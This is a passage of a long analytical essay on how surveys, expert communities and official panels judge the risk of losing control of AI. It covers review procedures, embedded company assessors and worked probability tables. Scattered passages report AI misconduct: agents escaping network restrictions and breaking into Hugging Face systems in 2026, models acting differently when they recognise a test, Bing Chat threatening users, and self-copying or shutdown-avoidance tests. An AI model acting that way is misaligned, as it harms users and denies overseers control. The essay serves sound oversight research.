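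It is also unclear which opinion now protects a scientist's reputation. Warning about loss of control can get a researcher invited to the Security Council, but it can also annoy companies that employ many AI scientists, and the United States voted against the panel's appointment. The panel's next annual report will inform a meeting of governments in May 2027, and readers will be able to compare it with the previous one. If reviewers are following the evidence, some of their statements about control should eventually become weaker and others stronger.

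## What surveys and field studies show about the dispute over AI risk

In surveys, the typical AI researcher gives disaster a small but far from negligible probability, and few name it as their main worry. The field is therefore not close to agreeing that loss of control is a fantasy, or that it is cause for alarm. Official reviewers could reach a worried or a reassuring conclusion without having to explain why they disagreed with nearly all researchers.

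### How likely do experts think a catastrophe is?

The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. In May and June 2026 the institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. They gave separate answers for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030.

| Median expert's probability of catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
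|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. A reader who thought the two scenarios equally likely, and ignored anything in between, would put the risk this century at about 6%.

The experts thought smaller disasters were much more likely. They gave a median probability of 62% that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, compared with 35% among the general public.

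In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed a group closer to a random sample of the profession than the institute's panel. In late 2023 they wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 (about 15%) answered. Each respondent saw one of three questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

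| What would happen | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause it | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |

The last outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was inconsistent, but the median probability for the narrower outcome was twice as high. Naming a mechanism may have made the disaster easier to imagine. People also favour round numbers, so a modest difference in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%. The means are closer together than the medians.

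Wording had a larger effect on dates. Researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but the same chance that every occupation would be automated only by 2116, although the two achievements are nearly the same. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the experimenters asked. The 5% figure is therefore poor evidence of how likely disaster is, though it is good evidence that many researchers do not consider it absurd.

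Most people who received the 2023 survey did not answer it. About 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. The share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from 9%, if every non-respondent would have given a lower chance, to 94%, if all of them would have given at least 5%.

Worried volunteers are unlikely to have produced the survey's median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction or disempowerment. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace points out that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that about 95% of those who started answering reached the end. Respondents who had given little thought to smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, though someone who has barely considered a question may say "5%" just to mean "probably not".

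Some sceptics declined to take the survey. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because many were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that such objections might explain a tenth of the refusals. If everyone who refused for that reason would have answered below 5%, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the share answering 5% or more would fall from 58% to 53%.

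### The worry that comes first

In mid-2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI, for *What are AI researchers worried about?*. Only 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% who named malicious use and 9% who named misinformation. Most (87%) thought AI's benefits outweighed or equalled its risks.

This is consistent with the 2023 survey, because someone can put a 5% chance on extinction and still worry more about fake news. The 3% depends on how the researchers sorted the answers, since they put "alignment and control" (4%) and human disempowerment (1%) in separate categories. Adding these to the 3% gives up to 8%, depending on how many answers fell into more than one category.

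O'Donovan and colleagues report a 7.6% response rate, which matches the share of invited people who started the survey. The 4,260 responses they analysed came from about 4% of those invited. Their sample is larger than the 2023 one but more vulnerable to bias from who chose to answer.

People on both sides have read too much into these surveys. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) claims a "broad consensus" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat, a stronger claim than a median of 5% can support. O'Donovan and colleagues advise policymakers to work on existing concerns "rather than speculating on future potential risks". But a government cannot work out from a list of people's main worries how much to spend on a less likely and much larger harm.

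The answer also depends heavily on which group is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event about AI risk gave a median answer of around 50% to a question adapted from the 2023 survey. AI safety leaders who attended a 2026 summit gave 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. A commenter on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* pointed out that people who think human-level AI is far away are less likely to become AI safety leaders.

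### Does knowing the arguments make people worry?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looked for the beliefs behind experts' estimates of "P(doom)", slang for the probability a person assigns to an AI catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people with a background in AI, and 111 replied. Of these, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks were generally overstated. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements.

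In a survey of experts, Field describes two outlooks. Some see AI as a controllable tool, believe people can always switch it off, and want it developed sooner. Others expect advanced AI to behave like an agent with drives of its own. The beliefs within each outlook tend to go together, but that would also happen if opinions lay along a continuous scale, so the survey does not show that experts fall into two camps.

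Many respondents did not know the standard arguments. Only 21% had a fair knowledge of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would use similar means to achieve them, such as avoiding being switched off. Another 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. People who knew more about it were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so differences in knowledge accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers.

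The difference was larger for *scalable oversight* (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors). Among people who knew the subject, 15% thought we could always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. However, people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, just as people who can explain astrological terms are probably more likely than average to believe in astrology. About ten of Field's respondents were safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship programme that supported the survey, and they could account for part of the link between familiarity and concern.

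Field also randomly assigned respondents one of four short texts, including part of the Bill Joy article that had alarmed nanotechnology researchers in 2000. Their opinions hardly changed. This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics just need to hear the arguments, because only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each text. An experiment that small could easily miss a moderate effect, and years of reading might change opinions even if one passage does not.

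### What researchers feel able to say

Interviews give more direct evidence about reputation. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewers sought people who worked on the subject or had thought deeply about it, so these answers are weak evidence about the whole profession.

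Researchers at the leading companies said they discussed the possibility regularly and that their managers encouraged this. University researchers were more sceptical. One PhD student said that anyone who raised it in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A company researcher thought academics avoided the subject for fear of losing funding, but that is an outsider's impression.

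These remarks suggest respectability bias among academics, though they come from only two people. Academics also have good reasons for caution. Early AI researchers made promises they could not keep, and after a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973, Britain's Science Research Council cut its support for the field. Another slump followed in the late 1980s. A scientist who remembers those years may doubt grand predictions because earlier ones failed, because colleagues lost their grants as a result, or both.

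Companies face the opposite pressures. People who expect transformative AI are more likely to join them, and investors reward ambitious claims. Company researchers also see the newest systems first, so their confidence may partly reflect better evidence. Field and colleagues cannot separate these explanations, but the interviews suggest that which opinion is safe for a researcher's reputation depends on where they work.

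How freely researchers can discuss such ideas may also depend on their seniority. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) takes up the subject that had worried the PhD student. Its authors include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Eric Horvitz, who had co-chaired the 2009 panel that was sceptical of the idea. They may not expect an intelligence explosion, but people with their reputations can write about the possibility without much fear of ridicule.

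### AI safety as a community

Social scientists have also studied the people most worried about AI risk. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Many members come from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to do good, or from longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future.

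The study examines four activities that hold this community together: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. It describes an imaginary student who joins a reading group, chooses a career to reduce AI risk, takes a job building language models, and reads safety papers on the community's forums in the evenings. Money helped the community grow. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, supported many of the community's people and projects. The fund dissolved when FTX went bankrupt that year, but the community survived.

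In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues found that the AI safety community relies heavily on trust and reputation. Forums let researchers publish quickly and let people without university posts be heard. But if readers share the writer's assumptions, they may all miss the same mistake. By the earlier rule for correlated forecasts, if 50 people's errors have a correlation of 0.5, their average judgment is about as reliable as that of two independent judges. The same rule applies to sceptics who trained in the same departments.

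Ahmed and colleagues explain how beliefs about AI risk spread, but this doesn't show whether those beliefs are true. A study of heart surgeons would also find career advice, specialised vocabulary and trusted leaders. The AI safety community is unusual because its central prediction has not yet been decisively tested, which makes a shared error harder to correct.

The community also draws its own boundaries. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that its members often treat research on bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal to AI safety, although this research also aims to prevent harm from AI. Critics do the same when they treat long-term risks as a distraction. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) cites work by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh that found four kinds of relationship between the two sides: confrontation, avoidance, coexistence in separate compartments, and attempts to connect the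 two.

### "Doomers" and "deniers"

Much of the name-calling is what Gieryn called boundary-work. Sceptics have called warnings about superintelligence "science fiction" and the people who give them "doomers". The computer scientist Oren Etzioni published a quotation comparing Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, to Donald Trump, and later apologised.

Some researchers who worry about AI risk call scepticism about it "denial". Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, titled a 2021 paper on the sceptics "AI Risk Denialism". The word brings to mind people who reject climate science, but those people reject measurements of warming that has already happened, whereas nobody has measured the probability that superintelligent AI would escape control.

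The accusation of "safety-washing", which means presenting ordinary product improvements as safety work, is more useful. Outsiders can check it by asking whether a measure reduces a particular danger or only improves the product.

Companies have also paid to spread doubt. Tobacco companies presented the link between smoking and cancer as unresolved for decades, because uncertainty helped them avoid regulation. AI companies could do the same if fear of losing control of AI threatened their profits. That is a reason to check who funds a sceptical argument, but most scepticism about superintelligence looks like ordinary intellectual disagreement.

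### How far does the comparison with assemblers go?

| | Molecular manufacturing | Loss of control of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early advocates | Drexler, an engineer outside mainstream chemistry | Good, a mathematician, and later Bostrom and Yudkowsky, from outside mainstream AI research |
| Promise and danger | Assemblers would bring both | Very capable AI would bring both |
| Scientists' fears | Losing a new and growing budget | Ridicule and another funding slump, mainly in universities |
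| Physical evidence | A few reactions controlled by microscope tips | Working agents that have got past restrictions |
| Eminent scientists | Smalley, the best-known, was opposed | Hinton and Bengio give warnings, and others disagree |
| Industry | A trade association opposed a study | Companies sell the technology, and some of their leaders stress its dangers |
| Pace | No assembler after 40 years | Large changes within months |

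The two cases are fairly similar in the first three rows, but they are not independent stories about outsiders. Drexler later worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and people interested in one technology were often interested in the other. The AI warning also had more respectable origins, because Good was an established statistician who had worked with Alan Turing.

The most important difference between the AI and nanotechnology disputes is the physical evidence. In 2003 nobody could test a molecular assembler, because none existed. Researchers can now give an AI agent a task, tell it to shut down, and observe what it does. The 2006 nanotechnology committee would have been in a comparable position if primitive assemblers had already existed and had sometimes ignored their instructions. It would still have had to guess at the behavior of much more capable assemblers, just as the behavior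 of much more capable AI systems remains speculative.

Commercial interests are harder to compare. The NanoBusiness Alliance wanted Congress to forget about Drexler's machines, whereas Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale disaster at 10–25%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Such warnings may work as advertising, as Salvaggio argued, and may also encourage rules that only large companies can afford to follow. But some warnings are older than the products. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

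### The case for a different analogy

One could object that assemblers are the wrong comparison. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to change the world greatly, but reject the picture of it as a separate species that might become superintelligent and act on its own. They use "normal technology" to describe present AI, to predict its foreseeable future, and to recommend how to treat it.

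Their prediction depends on the difference between inventing something and using it. After researchers develop a new ability, companies have to turn it into products, people have to start using those products, and organisations have to change how they work. In slides on the same argument, Narayanan points to a large gap between models and products, because a model can do well on tests without being useful. If the later steps are slow, people will have time to notice failures and correct them.

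On this view, a large but gradual transformation is more likely than a sudden one or none, but thinking about assemblers leads people to consider only those two extremes. Policy should therefore concentrate on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. According to the essay's summary, drastic measures to control superintelligence would make things "much worse" if AI turns out to be a normal technology. For example, restricting advanced AI to a few licensed companies could increase inequality and give those companies too much power.

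The 2026 reply *AI is not normal technology* suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it doesn't make the essay's argument wrong. A better reply is that slow adoption does not limit every danger. An AI system that speeds up AI research needs only one user, the company that built it. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, 17 of the 25 researchers expected companies or governments to keep the most capable systems increasingly to themselves. The agents that broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems in 2026 did so during training and testing, before any customer had adopted them.

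Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that breaking into a company's systems is far from gaining lasting power, and that better security is a normal remedy. That answer is reasonable for today's agents, but it becomes weaker if AI research speeds up enough that the next agents arrive before companies have fixed their security. They have at least tried to make predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology.

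### What can we still learn from the assembler dispute?

The comparison cannot support a forecast of whether superintelligence will arrive. Assemblers never did, but few well-funded groups tried to build them, while companies are spending enormous sums on AI and its abilities have repeatedly exceeded forecasts. Unfair treatment of Drexler also doesn't make today's AI warnings true. The suspicion that scientists dismiss dangers to protect their funding needs new evidence in the case of AI, since some of the best-funded people in the field now give the warnings.

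Nanotechnology researchers applied a double standard when they promised a revolution but called the futurists' revolution unscientific. The same double standard is still worth looking for in arguments about AI. Someone who accepts that AI will soon cure most diseases, but wants to see a working superintelligence before discussing loss of control, makes the same mistake. So does someone who predicts catastrophe from test scores but demands finished products before believing in any benefit.

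The assembler dispute is also a reason to check how many experts have examined an argument before counting how many reject it. Few chemists had worked through *Nanosystems* when the profession formed its opinion of Drexler, and most of the AI experts in Field's survey knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence. Their opinions may still be right, but a few experts who have studied an argument and found a mistake provide much stronger evidence against it than a hundred who reject it without having studied it.

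## Procedures that could make official AI risk reviews more accurate

Academies and governments could change some of the rules that let past reviews go wrong. Few official panels have tried the changes discussed here, so the evidence comes mostly from forecasting studies, outside assessments of AI companies, and those failed reviews.

### Writing the question

When congressional negotiators narrowed the nanotechnology study in 2003, even the Foresight Institute's representative in Washington missed the change. If sponsors had to publish each draft of a statement of task, with a reason for every edit, opponents could object before the final vote. But lobbyists who know that drafts will become public can make their requests before anyone writes the first one. Even then, readers could compare the study's final question with the claim that prompted it.

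The statement should also include separate questions about whether the technology is possible, whether anyone can build it, when it might arrive, and how much it would matter. A separate answer about timing would have shown readers how much the White House committee's 2016 advice depended on superintelligent AI being decades away.

Asking separate questions would also help an academy that refuses work when the evidence is thin. The panel could answer "nobody knows" about the date and still say something useful about the physics. But it might give that answer to all four questions, so the sponsor should also ask which research would reduce the uncertainty.

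### Choosing the members

Chemists rejected the argument for molecular assemblers when few people had studied it. To avoid this, a panel should hear from the people who know a claim best, including its most capable defenders and critics. Experiments on reviewers suggest that the choice of panel members matters more than most changes in procedure, but they don't indicate which mix of members is best.

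Not every defender needs a vote, but defenders and critics could each check the panel's description of their argument before publication. This seems practical, because Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues found in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that sceptics and worried participants summarised each other's arguments well.

Members should disclose their reputational interests as well as their financial ones. Changing sides would embarrass a chemist who has called assemblers nonsense for twenty years, or a campaigner who has built a career on the danger of AI. A short list of each member's past statements about the claim would be enough.

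Even financial disclosure is often incomplete. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examines a 2024 article by 17 academics who wanted strong evidence before any far-reaching AI regulation. Five of them had company ties that the article did not disclose. One was a vice president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI or data companies. The article later gained a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note didn't name the authors or the companies.

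When panel members disclose their interests, readers know where to look for bias, but having an interest does not make a member wrong. A panel that excluded everyone with an interest would lose most of the people who understand the newest AI systems.

### How much evidence to require

When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he said the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Few people would disagree with that, but Casper and colleagues argue that a very high standard of evidence can make evidence harder to get, because the existing evidence is lopsided.

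Companies choose what to reveal. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also tend to study what they can measure easily. A clean record can be misleading too, as it was for the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine times before the 1986 disaster. If each flight had a 4% chance of disaster, the chance of nine safe flights in a row would still be 69%.

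Casper and colleagues distinguish between *substantive* and *process* regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their AI systems, while process regulation governs how they do it, for instance by making them register large models, report incidents or document their risk assessments. Because process rules produce evidence, weak evidence is a reason to adopt them, even though it can be a reason to delay substantive rules.

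In the earlier example, a warning had a 2% chance of being true and the possible loss was 1,000 units, so a precaution costing 50 units wasn't worth taking. An investigation costing 1 unit could still be worthwhile if it would reveal whether the warning was true in time to act.

| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Take the precaution now | 50 |
| Do nothing | 20 |
| Investigate, and act if the warning is confirmed | 2 |
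| The same, if the investigation misses half of true warnings | 11.5 |

Even a poor investigation is better than either alternative here. It would be worth nothing if its result came too late to use.

Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that could produce evidence, including independent risk assessments, whistleblower protections, and giving regulators the full documents while publishing edited versions. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they compared fully required independent assessments, though China, the European Union and South Korea had partial requirements.

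They underrate the burden of paperwork, though. They call the danger of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" compared with the risks of AI, without estimating either. That is plausible for a company that spends billions on computers, but less so for a small one. They also invite readers to guess which quotations come from tobacco and fossil-fuel lobbyists and which from opponents of AI regulation. The similarity between the quotations proves that people can abuse a call for more evidence, but it doesn't prove that Newsom did so.

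Rishi Bommasani, who led the 2024 article, published a later version in *Science* in July 2025 with 19 colleagues. They argued that evidence should guide AI policy and that policy should help produce evidence faster. They favoured tests before release, more openness from companies, monitoring after release, and protection for outside researchers. This is close to what Casper and colleagues wanted. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether governments should restrict AI while they wait for more evidence.

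An official panel that finds the evidence insufficient can say which cheap measures would produce more evidence, without taking sides on regulation. The 2006 nanotechnology committee did part of this when it recommended experiments.

Researchers also disagree about who should judge the evidence. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes one of the field's largest conferences. Its members have the expertise, but according to Casper and colleagues, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at the 2023 meeting, so a consensus formed there would need the same disclosures as any other.

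### Deciding in advance what would change the panel's mind

A review panel can list *triggers* in advance, meaning observations that would raise or lower its concern. This makes it harder for a sceptic to respond to each new demonstration by asking for a harder one, or for a worried researcher to treat every result as a bad sign. Each trigger needs a date and a description precise enough for an outsider to tell whether it has occurred.

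The panel should also say how its estimate would change if the trigger did not occur. A consistent forecaster's present estimate must equal the average of the two possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each is. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a worried forecaster who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25%. A reassuring result has a 20% chance of appearing and would lower the estimate to 6.2%. If it doesn't appear, the estimate must rise to 29.7%. So a panel that would be alarmed if an AI failed a safety test should be at least slightly reassured if it passes, and members who say that no result could reassure them should not be alarmed by any result.

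Good triggers are hard to find. The best one in the study was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that an AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, on average. Worried participants mostly wanted to know how research on aligning AI would go, while sceptics looked for evidence that lethal technologies had been developed or that AI systems were actually seeking power. A panel may therefore need two lists of triggers, and it shouldn't expect them to settle the disagreement by 2030.

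Triggers can also fail because the tests behind them can mislead. A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, and a company can train a model to pass a particular test without making it safer.

### Private estimates and signed dissents

A panel can ask each member to write down an estimate, with reasons, before any discussion, so that a senior member's opinion doesn't become everyone's. Members then argue, revise their estimates privately, and publish both rounds. Lane and colleagues showed in experiments that reviewers move towards other people's opinions, but they didn't test this procedure on a panel that spends months on one subject. The procedure's weakness is that members who trained in the same departments may share a mistake before they meet.

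The panel should publish the range of opinion along with any average. Suppose five members put the risk of a catastrophe at 0.1% and five put it at 25%. The ordinary average is 12.6%. The geometric average, which some forecasters prefer because it gives less weight to the highest numbers, is 1.6%. Neither figure matches any member's estimate. If a precaution is worth taking only when the risk exceeds 5%, the decision would depend on which average the panel used.

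Panel members with outlying estimates can explain their reasons in minority views, which the National Academies already let members publish. Requiring signatures discourages frivolous dissent, but it may also silence junior members who fear being called crackpots. Panels could keep the estimates anonymous and ask for signatures only on written arguments. The report should say how many members signed each minority view, to make it harder for lobbyists to present one dissenter's opinion as widely shared.

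### When sceptics and worried forecasters worked together

In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree design a study together and try to agree in advance on what each result would mean. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with AI risk in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts. They spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts, and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

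| | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI better than humans at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

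The study counted human extinction or an almost permanent collapse of civilisation as an existential catastrophe. The two sides' estimates began 250-fold apart and ended about 170-fold apart. Not all of that change came from the discussion. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three cited the extra attention politicians and the public were paying to AI risk after GPT-4 came out as a reason.

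The institute's 2022 tournament had much the same result. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, didn't change either side's views much.

Still, the eight weeks showed where the two sides disagreed. Both expected very capable AI this century, but they differed over how fast the world can change, whether AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Sceptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments. An official panel could explain its disagreements to a minister in the same way, even if no member changed their estimate of the risk.

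Participants on each side said they would learn a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds. That may be sensible, since a trusted colleague might know something new, but it is also a little worrying, because a whole group could stay wrong while everyone waits for someone else to change their mind first.

The study was small, and most of the sceptics were general forecasters, not AI researchers who had argued against the danger. We therefore can't infer from it how two months of discussion would affect Narayanan and Yudkowsky. Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, also helped to find the worried participants.

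Scientists in other fields report changing their minds somewhat more often. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of those who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported some change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Most of them could run experiments, which is impossible for predictions about the year 2100. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* also warns that collaborators who look for an experiment on which every theory makes a prediction may choose one that misses the main dispute.

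### Assessors inside the companies

Most official panels see only what AI companies choose to publish, and a panel that takes a year to report may describe systems no longer in use. Short updates, like the UN panel's brief on the 2026 incident, reduce this delay but get less scrutiny than annual reports. Companies have begun to give outsiders access beyond what they publish.

In early 2026 METR ran a one-month pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the reasoning they write before answering, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic went further in October by giving a METR team "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). EconoTimes reported that the team's six members received company equipment and desks (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees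 Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

The companies keep some control over what these assessors publish.

| Assessment | What the assessors could see | The company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR on misalignment at Anthropic, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact, but made no redactions |
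| METR on automated research at Anthropic, November 2026 | The private report and much other unpublished data | Could redact unpublished information, and METR could disclose that it had |
| METR staff inside Anthropic | Similar to an employee | No veto, but can require narrow redactions |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Whatever falls within an agreed scope | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

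A veto does the most harm when a company can choose among several reviews. Suppose a company's AI is dangerous, and each reviewer has a 20% chance of missing the danger. If the company commissions three independent reviews and publishes only the most favorable, the chance that the public reads a reassuring one rises to 49%. A company can no longer do this with reviewers once it gives up its veto over what they publish. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given up such a veto. METR's right to say whether redactions affected its findings is nearly as useful, because it lets readers know when something important is missing.

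The reviews themselves are the best evidence that access matters. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low in July 2026. But they thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, and less because of safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version persuaded them that its monitoring was weaker than it looked, which an official panel with only the public version would have missed.

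METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, was similarly mixed. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), about a report from that February, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. In October and November, METR accepted a company's conclusion but rejected part of the argument for it, a distinction that many official reviews have failed to make.

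Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its authority at any time. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its employees have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, and argues that accountants with such ties would have to step aside from an audit. The objection about authority is stronger than the one about social ties. METR's unfavourable findings show that it will criticise Anthropic in public, but only a law could guarantee access for future critics.

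Funding reviews without compromising their independence is also difficult. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate, but it and its partner, the consultancy Accenture, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. A levy on AI companies, paid to a public body that chooses the evaluators, would make evaluators less financially dependent on the companies they review.

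Embedded assessors can also be slow. METR's November review covered models as of 15 July, 113 days earlier. At the pace of progress the UN panel cites, the length of task that leading systems can complete would have grown by 60% to 90% in that time. Official panels could use more recent evidence if assessors gave them unredacted findings in confidence before publication.

### One vague verdict, rewritten

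*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the risk that misaligned models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". One reader might take this to mean a 1% chance, and another a one-in-a-million chance.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is more specific, because it divides the case into eight claims. One is that severe, pervasive, unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely", and another is that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". This is a clear improvement, but these terms still allow a wide range of probabilities. If "very unlikely" means 1–10% and "somewhat likely" means 55–75%, the chance that such misalignment exists and the harm from it goes unmitigated could be anywhere from 0.25% to 4.5%.

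Suppose an official panel has written: "Loss of control is unlikely in the near future but deserves attention." The table shows how it could rewrite that sentence. **Every estimate in it is invented for illustration.**

| Claim | Median estimate (range) | Main evidence | What would change the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laws of nature allow an AI that could escape human control | 99% (95–99.9%) | Human brains show that matter can plan and deceive | Very little |
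| Developers could build one by extending present methods | 70% (20–95%) | AI agents manage longer tasks each year but still make basic mistakes | Lower if progress stops for two years |
| One exists by the end of 2030 | 20% (5–50%) | Agents got past network restrictions in 2026, but people stopped them | Higher if, in a sealed test by the end of 2027, an agent copies itself and survives a week of attempts to delete it |
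| If so, it escapes for at least 30 days by then | 10% (2–40%) | Barriers failed in 2026, but companies know how to improve them | Lower if outside assessors attack the barriers for a year and fail |
| If it escapes, it kills more than a million people | 2% (0.1–20%) | Theoretical arguments on both sides, and no past cases | Lower if governments show in exercises that they can quickly shut down affected data centres |

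The third estimate already allows for the first two, so only the last three should be multiplied. Multiplying their medians gives a risk of 0.04%, or one in 2,500. Multiplying the highest estimates gives 4%, and multiplying the lowest gives one in a million. The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 10 on whether such an AI will exist, 20 on whether it will escape, and 200 on what it would do next. A minister who has time for only one more briefing should ask about the last question, because the estimates differ most there.

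The triggers should follow the consistency rule. Suppose the panel gives the agent a 15% chance of surviving the sealed test, and would raise its third estimate from 20% to 60% if the agent survived. If no agent survives by the deadline, the panel should lower that estimate to about 13%.

The table also omits some routes to losing control. For example, people might gradually hand over decisions to AI until nobody can take them back, without any AI escaping. Ord and colleagues argued about collider safety that a calculated risk should include an allowance for the chance that the argument behind it is wrong. The panel should therefore add a line for routes it has not considered.

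### Are the numbers too precise?

*AI Snake Oil*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, calls it meaningless to estimate the probability of such risks, because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". They are right that a figure like 0.04% would look far more scientific than it is. But a government that takes no precaution has in effect decided that the risk is below some threshold, even if nobody writes the threshold down. A panel can round its figures and say whether its advice would be the same at both ends of the range. If it would not, the minister needs to know at what probability the advice changes.

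Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests a way to show how little evidence a probability estimate is based on. If three sides of a die are visible, one with a star and two blank, the chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from one in six to four in six, depending on the three hidden sides. A guess of one in three doesn't show that range. Lohn recommends asking experts two extra questions: how strong is the evidence for a danger, and how strong is the evidence against it?

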